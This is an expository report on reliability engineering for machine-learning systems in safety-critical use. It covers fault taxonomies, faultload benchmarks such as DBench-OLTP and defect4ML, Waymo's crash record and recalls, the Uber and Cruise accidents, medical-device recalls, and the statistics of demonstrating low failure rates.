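# Reliability engineering for machine-learning systems in safety-critical use, and the role of faultload benchmarks

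## Faults, reliability and what a faultload benchmark is

Reliability engineering aims to keep a system working correctly for as long as people depend on it. Engineers developed it for hardware, extended it to software, and now have to apply it to machine learning (ML). An ML program's behaviour comes from a model fitted to example data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Such models help to drive cars, read medical scans and control machines, where a wrong output can injure or kill. An ML component is a software component whose function depends on a trained model, and an ML-based system is a system with at least one such component. One way to compare methods for making these systems reliable is to test the methods on a faultload benchmark, which is a standard, shared set of faults with rules and measures.

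A pedestrian detector illustrates most of the problems in this field. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for cars that runs only in a driving simulator and has public code and data. Radar detects an object ahead, and the software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network of about 7.5 million parameters, trained to draw a box around a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network measures how much the image differs from the training data, and hand-written rules reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

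The system can fail in two ways, both of which Borg and colleagues rate as potentially fatal. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake. Or it may brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. They published a safety case along with the system: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

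### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure occurs when wrong service reaches the user. For example, SMIRK's network learns from text files that give the centre, width and height of each pedestrian's box. Suppose the script that writes those files had a bug that put the box's corner where the centre should go. The bug is the fault, and it stays dormant until somebody runs the script. Then it becomes active and produces a series of errors: first misplaced boxes in the training files, then wrong weights in the network, and finally a misplaced box on a camera image. If the car fails to brake because of that box, the system has failed.

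Many errors never cause a failure. A misplaced bounding box has no effect if the system ignores its exact position, and an error in memory may vanish when the program overwrites it. Redundant components can also stop an error before it reaches the system's output, whether or not anyone designed them to do so.

Some ML papers use the words differently. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) calls a mistake in the code a bug, and calls it a fault only once it makes the software operate incorrectly. What Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault therefore does not yet count as a fault. Under their 2004 definitions, a bug is one kind of fault.

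A program fault is a human mistake in the code that builds, trains or runs a model. A data fault is a defect in the training data. SMIRK's developers required every pedestrian to have a correct label and a bounding box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole figure. An image that breaks either rule contains a data fault. A hardware fault is a physical defect or disturbance, such as a stray particle flipping a bit in the memory that stores the weights. An input fault is corrupted, missing or out-of-range input to a running model, such as an image from a dirty camera. Avižienis and colleagues divide faults much more finely, using eight yes-or-no distinctions. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely.

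A model can have none of these faults and still not be good enough. SMIRK's images show eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue, all upright. The only child is a boy and the only road worker is a man. A detector trained on such images, as its developers intended, may well miss somebody sitting on the road. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency. The established car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed.

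Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so an insufficiency such as the missing images could be called a fault. But insufficiencies are hard to collect the way people collect bugs, because there is no faulty line to correct and no corrected version to compare with the original.

### Four ways to deal with faults

The 2004 taxonomy groups the remedies into four categories. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, and SMIRK's developers practised it when they had reviewers formally inspect the requirements before finalising them. Fault removal finds and corrects faults that do get in, mainly through testing and debugging. Fault tolerance keeps the service correct when a fault is present. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often faults will occur and what their consequences will be.

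In SMIRK, the second network and the hand-written rules provide fault tolerance by acting as a runtime monitor, a component that checks a running model's outputs and rejects or overrides those it classifies as unsafe. Monitors also have weaknesses. Borg and colleagues found the second network highly unreliable on close-up images and switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres. They also made rejections permanent, so an object rejected once stays rejected. This guards against ghost braking, but if the monitor wrongly rejects a real pedestrian even once, SMIRK will not brake for that pedestrian during the rest of the encounter.

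Engineers measure fault tolerance by the coverage factor, c, which is the probability that, when a fault occurs, the system detects and handles it before it causes a failure. If faults occur at a rate φ, failures occur at a rate of at most (1 − c)φ. An experimenter can estimate c by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults into a running system and measuring the fraction it handles. Estimating φ requires records from actual use, because in fault injection the experimenter chooses how many faults to introduce.

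### Reliability, safety and accuracy

Reliability in the strict sense is a probability: the chance that a system works without failure over a stated time in stated conditions. Krishnan (2003), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a set of lecture slides, puts it as the probability that the system survives throughout the interval from 0 to t. Call it R(t). In the simplest model, a system that has survived so far always has the same chance of failing in the next short moment, λ per hour. R then shrinks in proportion to itself, dR/dt = −λR, and since R(0) = 1, the solution is

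R(t) = exp(−λt).

With one failure per 10,000 hours on average, λ is 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 hours is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. (Demonstrating a rate that low takes a great deal of testing.)

The phrase "in stated conditions" matters more for software than for a ball bearing, because code does not wear out. A finished model mostly gives the same output for the same input, and its failures look random because the situations it meets are random. So λ describes a model together with its operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations that the system meets in real use. Borg and colleagues confined SMIRK to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. The same model would have a different λ on a city street at dusk.

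Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, and reliability as continuity of correct service. An emergency brake that switched itself off and lit a warning light at every doubtful image would be unreliable but fairly safe, since the driver would know to take over. A brake that almost never failed, but stopped the car suddenly on a motorway when it did, would be reliable and still dangerous.

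Accuracy on a test set does not settle either question. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted image by image. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in five consecutive images, or half a second at the camera's ten images a second, would be 0.07 to the fifth power, about one in 600,000. If misses cluster, so that a person in an unusual coat goes undetected in every image, the chance could be as high as 7%. The test-set score would be the same in both cases. SMIRK separately requires that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian at most once.

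False alarms show the same gap. The requirements allow 0.1% false positives per image. At that rate, a detector that continuously processed ten images a second would produce 36 false positives an hour, too many for drivers to accept if each one triggered the brake. But SMIRK uses the network only when the radar detects an imminent collision, and later checks can still block the brake. Borg and colleagues also count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area the two cover together. They show images in which a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian fails this test and so counts as a false positive, although braking would have been right.

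### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

Ordinary software assurance assumes that engineers can specify what a program should do, read the code to find out why it does something else, and repeat a test with the same result. ML weakens all three assumptions. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, the settings chosen before training and the training algorithm. Morovati and colleagues note that people can hardly debug behaviour that exists only as weights. For example, a reviewer can read all of SMIRK's Python code and learn very little about which pedestrians it will miss.

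A complete specification is missing too. SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and no one can turn that into a rule about pixels. Its developers instead specified rates, such as 93% accuracy within 80 metres. A single wrong output therefore doesn't prove that there is a bug, because it may be one of the mistakes that the requirement allows.

Training also usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so two runs of the same code on the same data can produce different models with different scores. If a developer fixes a bug and accuracy rises by one point, the rise may be due to chance, and she has to train both versions several times to find out whether the fix caused it.

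The worst faults for a developer are silent ones, which give wrong or poor results without a crash or an error message. Alongside more obvious symptoms, Morovati and colleagues list several silent ones, such as a model that performs worse than it should or software that behaves unexpectedly and reports no error. The invented bug in the conversion script would be silent, and training would run to the end. If the same script had also prepared the test images, even the test score would look good, because the predictions and the supposedly true boxes would be wrong in the same way.

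Ordinary programs have incomplete specifications too. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a service can meet its specification and still be unacceptable, which they attribute to a fault in the specification. But a pedestrian detector's specification is incomplete from the start, and careful drafting cannot fix it.

### Where the faultload came from

The idea of a standard set of faults predates the current concern with ML. Computer makers had long used benchmarks to compare the speed of their products, and in the 1990s researchers began to propose something similar for dependability, which covers reliability, availability, safety and related properties. Those proposals stayed preliminary and never won the recognition that speed benchmarks had, according to *Benchmarking the Impact of Faulty Drivers* (Albinet, Arlat and Fabre, 2008). DBench, a research project funded by the European Union,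 then tried to supply a common framework for off-the-shelf components and the systems built from them. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists its purposes as describing how dependable a system is, finding its weak parts, tuning it, and comparing it with competing products. *Dependability Benchmarking for Computer Systems* (Kanoun and Spainhower, 2008) later gathered the results, with contributions from companies such as IBM, Intel and Microsoft.

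The project's clearest example is DBench-OLTP, a five-part benchmark for online transaction processing, the database work behind orders and payments. Vieira and Madeira designed it in *A Dependability Benchmark for OLTP Application Environments* (2003).

The setup consists of the system under test, which can be any hardware and software that can run the workload, and a driver system that imitates the users, introduces the faults and records what happens. The workload comes from TPC-C, an established speed benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier whose staff enter orders, record payments and check stock.

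The faultload is the set of faults and stressful conditions that the experimenters apply. In the published trial it contained 97 faults, all mistakes that a database administrator might make: deleting a table, deleting some files or a whole disk of them, killing half the user sessions, and shutting down the operating system or the database engine without warning. Vieira and Madeira knew from field studies that software faults were also an important cause of failures, but they left these out because nobody had a well-established way to imitate them. An administrator's mistake is easy to imitate because the experimenter can use the same means as the administrator.

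The procedure begins with a baseline phase free of artificial faults. A series of injection slots follows, each with one fault. At the start of a slot, the experimenters restore the system to its original state so that damage cannot build up between slots. They let the system reach a steady maximum throughput, introduce the fault at a set time, and wait for as long as an administrator would typically need to notice it (two minutes for a deleted table, four for a deleted file). Then they diagnose the damage and start the recovery. The workload keeps running for a while afterwards, and at the end tests check the data for corruption.

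The benchmark measures transactions per minute and price per transaction, both with and without faults. It also counts data errors and measures the share of time the system was available, as measured at the server and at the users' terminals.

Vieira and Madeira ran the benchmark on ten systems, which took 50 working days. None of the systems corrupted any data. With one of the databases, changing two recovery settings, the log size and the interval between saved checkpoints, cut availability at the server from 86.1% to 74.2%, while a much faster computer changed it by less than four percentage points. One Linux system ranked eighth for speed but first for availability, so the best system depended on what the buyer wanted, which a benchmark of speed alone would not have shown.

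They also warn against reading the numbers as predictions. The results are relative, so they can help a buyer choose between two systems or help an administrator tune one, but they do not show how a system will perform in the field. In the second phase every slot contains a fault, and a slot may last little more than a quarter of an hour. A real database does not lose a file several times a day, so an availability of 86.1% reflects the experiment's schedule as much as the database's quality.

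Even the ranking of two systems can differ between the benchmark and real use. Let sᵢ be a system's availability under faults of type i, and wᵢ the share of the faultload that belongs to that type. The benchmark reports roughly the sum of wᵢsᵢ. A user's availability under faults depends on the sum of pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of type i among the faults that really occur. If one system copes better with deleted files and another with sudden shutdowns, their ranking depends on the weights, and replacing wᵢ with pᵢ may reverse it. In the DBench-OLTP trial, 54 of the 97 faults deleted either one file or one set of files. Vieira and Madeira chose the types of fault partly by how often they thought each occurs, but the number of faults within these types depends on how many tables and files the database has. This is reasonable for a comparison under equal conditions, but it doesn't provide an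 estimate of pᵢ.

A year later another DBench paper, *Generic Faultloads Based on Software Faults for Dependability Benchmarking* (2004), addressed the missing software faults. It describes the faultload as the most critical component of a dependability benchmark and says that it must be repeatable, portable, representative and generally accepted, which is very hard to achieve. Its proposed method uses field data about programming errors and imitates those errors by altering a program's executable code. The paper uses web servers as the test case.

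### What makes a benchmark standard

Five criteria for a good benchmark have become customary among bodies that publish speed benchmarks, such as SPEC. Arnold (2016) sets them out in *What is a Good Benchmark?*, a presentation for SPEC.

- Relevance: the benchmark resembles some class of real applications. Arnold separates how large that class is from how close the resemblance is.
- Reproducibility: repeated runs under the same conditions give the same results, and the description is detailed enough for others to rebuild the setup.
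- Fairness: competing systems can all run the benchmark and succeed on their merits, and no single vendor controls it.
- Verifiability: people can confirm that the results are accurate, with the help of automatic checks during the run.
- Usability: the benchmark is practical to run, which in Arnold's experience brings in more results and more accurate ones.

Morovati and colleagues apply the five criteria to collections of bugs. They regard relevance as the most important, but point out that a benchmark that suits one domain well has little use elsewhere, and one that tries to cover many domains means less in each. For a faultload, the problem of the w's and p's is also one of relevance, because a set of bugs can be reproducible, fair, verifiable and easy to use, and still consist of bugs that seldom do harm.

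Vieira and Madeira add that a benchmark is essentially an agreement, so a research group cannot make one a standard alone. Industry and users must accept it as representative enough to be useful. They therefore offered DBench-OLTP as a proposal. Morovati and colleagues go further with defect4ML, their collection of 100 bugs reported by developers. They call it the first standard benchmark of bugs in ML-based systems, arguing that it satisfies the five criteria. Under Vieira and Madeira's condition, it would also need to be accepted by others.

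They argue for such a benchmark because ML is spreading into safety-critical areas such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare, where systems need an acceptable level of reliability. Most software reliability engineering techniques rely on studying bugs, from their introduction to their repair, so researchers need a common set of bugs to compare and improve these techniques. Earlier studies often used artificial bugs, which may hide a tool's weaknesses, or a handful of real ones, which may not represent the rest.

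This argument is sound for debugging tools, since two tools tried on different bugs cannot be compared, but it is harder to extend to safety. DBench-OLTP tested fault tolerance by putting faults into a running system and measuring how well the system coped. A collection like defect4ML instead tests fault removal, by giving faulty programs to a testing or debugging tool and measuring how many faults the tool finds. Morovati and colleagues also cover only mistakes in program code, not faults in the data or in ML frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build models. A tool that found every bug of that kind would do nothing about a dirty camera, or about a correctly built detector that misses a person sitting on the road. How much such a benchmark can contribute to safety therefore depends on how many dangerous failures begin with a mistake in the code.

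## Failures of deployed systems: crash data, recalls and investigations

Crash reports, recalls and accident investigations are the natural place to learn how dangerous failures begin. There are many more of them than five years ago because much more ML is in use. Deployment has gone furthest in driving. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, up from about 50 million at the end of 2024. It runs driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

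The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list passed 1,200 entries in the summer of 2025, and most of them help to read medical images. Civil aviation has moved more slowly, and the European regulator, EASA, published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI only in November 2025. So the field evidence is plentiful for one company's cars, patchy for medical devices and almost absent for aircraft.

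### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Its own crash data come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

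The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, did its own analysis, though it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the federal reports that all companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. The 1,692 records covered only 977 incidents, because many were duplicates or updates. The researchers excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. They then read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human driver. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles.

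| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Any crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
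| | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark would predict, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the lower end.

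The choice of human benchmark affects the comparison more than chance does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area in earlier years. Waymo raises its injury benchmark because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, but removing that correction would lower the rate only to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the extra weight Waymo gives to busy neighbourhoods, where all drivers crash more often. That weighting is reasonable because Waymo's cars spend their time there. Readers who distrust it can use the IIHS figures instead, which still put Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco about 76% below the human rate.

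Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this effect using 167 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, drawn from a larger collection that covers all operators of automated driving systems. He found that people were hurt in a smaller share of driverless crashes than of comparable crashes with human drivers, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board, and its crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as its injury crashes did.

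The two independent analyses agree that the cars do well at avoiding the vehicle ahead. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. The rate at which other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind was 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval included no difference. Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

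Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found none in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one over the same distance in those areas. Waymo's results also can't be assumed to hold for its competitors, which publish little or no mileage data. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Within these limits, Waymo's safety record is strong, and any account of how ML fails on the road has to be consistent with it.

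### Recalls without collisions

When a company recalls driverless cars, it files a report with NHTSA, then changes the software or narrows the conditions in which the cars may drive. The cars rarely go back to a workshop. Waymo has filed several such reports since late 2025, and they describe failures that crash rates do not capture.

The best-documented failure concerns school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on while children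 might be crossing.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers identified the behaviour while investigating a rise in such incidents, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an urgent fix in all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete.

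Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks. In April 2026 six of them drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and took other measures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise a construction zone, gave priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. It updated the software on 3,871 cars in June and resumed freeway driving.

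*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision. California's motor vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It has no final remedy yet and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault Waymo had already corrected in software.

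On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, so the fault lay in its response rather than its sensors or detector. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely.

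These recalls are consistent with the crash record. None of the incidents in the school-bus or freeway recalls ended in a collision, so they don't count toward a crash rate, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. A company can therefore have an excellent injury record on city streets and a serious unsolved problem on freeways. In reliability theory, the two environments have different operational profiles, so success in one is weak evidence of reliability in the other.

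The recurrences also matter for faultload benchmarks. A real-bug benchmark usually pairs a faulty program with a corrected version, which assumes that someone knows the correction works. In both the school-bus and closed-lane cases, the company tested a fix and installed it across the fleet, but much the same behaviour recurred within a year.

### Two accidents that ended driverless programmes

According to Teoh and colleagues, two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. Investigators reconstructed both crashes in unusual detail.

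On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was plenty of time to stop. But the software repeatedly switched its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

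The software recognised that a collision was imminent about 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking. (SMIRK's developers had the same concern, and their permanent rejections have a similar drawback.) When the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but it was too late to avoid the pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car and relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

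The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In this report's terms, the accident combined a functional insufficiency with a failure of integration and human oversight. It is hard to find an ordinary bug in this sequence, since the code may have matched its design.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped. It then started moving again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. When Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month, it explained that the collision detection software had mistaken the impact for a side impact, and the programmed response to a side impact was to pull over out of traffic.

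Pulling over after a minor bump is a form of fault tolerance and a sensible way for a driverless car to limit harm, but in this case it caused some of the harm. The first impact might have been unavoidable for any driver, but a human who had just run somebody over would be very unlikely to drive on to clear the lane. This too looks like a functional insufficiency, since the situation didn't fit the system's categories. The collision software may also have contained an ordinary coding error, but the published accounts do not settle this.

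### Medical devices

Researchers studying medical devices work with recalls and complaints, because medicine has no equivalent of crashes per million miles. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 with its recall database. They found that 60 of the devices, or about 6%, had been involved in 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, followed by a delay or loss of function. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. "Measurement error" describes what the user saw, and the cause could be a bad model, a bad sensor or a bug in the display.

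The other 94% had no recall, but some of them may have had problems that nobody noticed. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied the adverse event reports that manufacturers and hospitals send to the FDA, for a similar number of devices. They concluded that the reporting system is not adequate for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion may never learn that it was wrong, and the reporting forms are better suited to hardware faults, such as a broken pump, than to a model that misses one kind of patient.

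Studies that test a device directly on patients give clearer results, but the results vary. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed, monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap in AUC.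 Even so, a hospital could not have detected this poor performance from crashes or error messages.

By contrast, a model for breast screening did well under real clinical conditions. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each image, or to screening where software decided which images needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the software detected 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Few devices on the FDA's list have evidence of that quality, so their typical performance is largely unknown and probably falls somewhere between these two examples.

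### Sorting the causes

The cases above can go into the fault categories from the first section, plus one for failures of integration and human oversight. Sorting them takes some judgement, since none of the sources uses these categories.

| Case | What went wrong | Most likely kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | No provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk; operator not watching | Functional insufficiency; integration and human oversight |
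| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Car mistook the type of collision and pulled over | Functional insufficiency |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | New prediction method triggered an older rule about blocking buses | Program fault, or integration |
| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Car detected the water but did not stop | Functional insufficiency |
| Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | Car missed the zone or put another hazard first | Functional insufficiency |
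| Epic Sepsis Model, 2021 | Model missed most cases at a new hospital | Functional insufficiency; possibly a data fault |

The school-bus case most resembles an ordinary software bug, because a change in a release with a known date triggered it and a patch was meant to remove it. But the failure came from combining a new prediction method, which may have been better on average than the old one, with a sensible rule about blocking buses. If the predictor is a trained model, it may contain no faulty line of code for a debugging tool to find.

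No case in the table is clearly a data fault, and none is a hardware or input fault. This does not show that such faults are rare, because six publicised cases are not a representative sample, and newspapers never report a flipped bit that a backup computer catches. Wrong or missing labels could well explain a car's failure to recognise a construction zone, but only Waymo could check. The table suggests that a collection of coding mistakes would have covered at most one of the six failures. Most of the others involve functional insufficiencies, which are the hardest to put into a benchmark.

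### What the records leave out

The most basic gap in the data is under-reporting, which affects both human drivers and automated cars. Human drivers do not report about half of all crashes to the police. Operators of automated cars had to report almost any contact until June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold, so comparing raw counts of reports makes automated cars look worse than they are. But operators write their own reports, which can be incomplete. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco accident left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, an omission for which Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

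To measure how much the written accounts omit, Jang had a language model classify from each narrative whether the crash was serious enough to report to the police, then compared the results with the coded fields on the same form. In 18% of the crashes where an airbag had gone off, the model classified the crash as too minor to report because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. The coded fields can mislead too, because a towed car doesn't always mean a serious crash. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159. Since the automated car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it, Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators, who collect any car that cannot resume driving by itself.

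A count of failures means little without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or patients treated. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines a public database of AI incidents with mileage data and estimates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles. However, the mileage data cover only California, while the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses. For most companies, even a rough rate like this can't be calculated. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

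The causes of failures are even harder to establish. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank in the school-bus, flooding and construction reports. The reports describe behaviour ("may slow but not stop") and sometimes the software change that preceded it, but never a line of code, a training set or a set of weights. To find out how often dangerous failures begin with programming mistakes, an outsider would need the company's own bug tracker.

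Finally, the software keeps changing while people measure its safety. Waymo combines all its releases in one crash rate, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a firm result. This is common practice in road-safety research, and it shows whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but it is much weaker evidence about the version on the road today. The faulty school-bus software was in wide use for about two months, which at the Waymo fleet's later pace of four million miles a week would be some 35 million miles. At a rate of about three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, a release that doubled the rate would add an average of 0.4 crashes before the next release replaced it.

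## What statistics can show about failure rates and faults

Failures as rare as serious crashes take a long time to observe. A short calculation shows how long, and also how much anyone can learn from a set of injected faults.

### How long a test has to last

A system that fails at a constant rate λ has a probability exp(−λt) of running for a time t without failure. Suppose an assessor wants to rule out a rate of λ or worse, and will accept a probability α that a lucky run fools her. The test must be long enough that a system with rate λ would get through it with probability α at most. Setting exp(−λt) = α and taking logarithms gives

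t = −ln(α)/λ.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so a failure-free test must last about three times the average interval between failures that the assessor wants to claim. The road figures below use the 2013 rates for American drivers from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016).

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free test needed |
|---|---|
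| At most one failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours |
| At most one failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion hours |
| At most one reported crash per 526,000 miles | 1.6 million miles |
| At most one reported injury per 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most one death per 92 million miles | 275 million miles |

Testing the first claim would take under two weeks with 100 copies of the system on test benches, while testing the second would take about 340 years with 1,000 copies. The second claim comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

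A single failure during the test raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so supporting the claim about deaths would take 435 million miles. Here, 95% confidence means only that a system with a failure rate of λ or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular system is good. To calculate that probability, the assessor has to state what she believed before the test.

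### Why debugging and patience are not enough

Engineers usually repair software when it fails, and reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement by fitting a curve to the failures seen as bugs are removed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this method to six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The paper then estimates how long the program would take to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

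Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers find the faults that cause failures most often first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing one of those faults barely improves reliability, and a bad repair can make it much worse.

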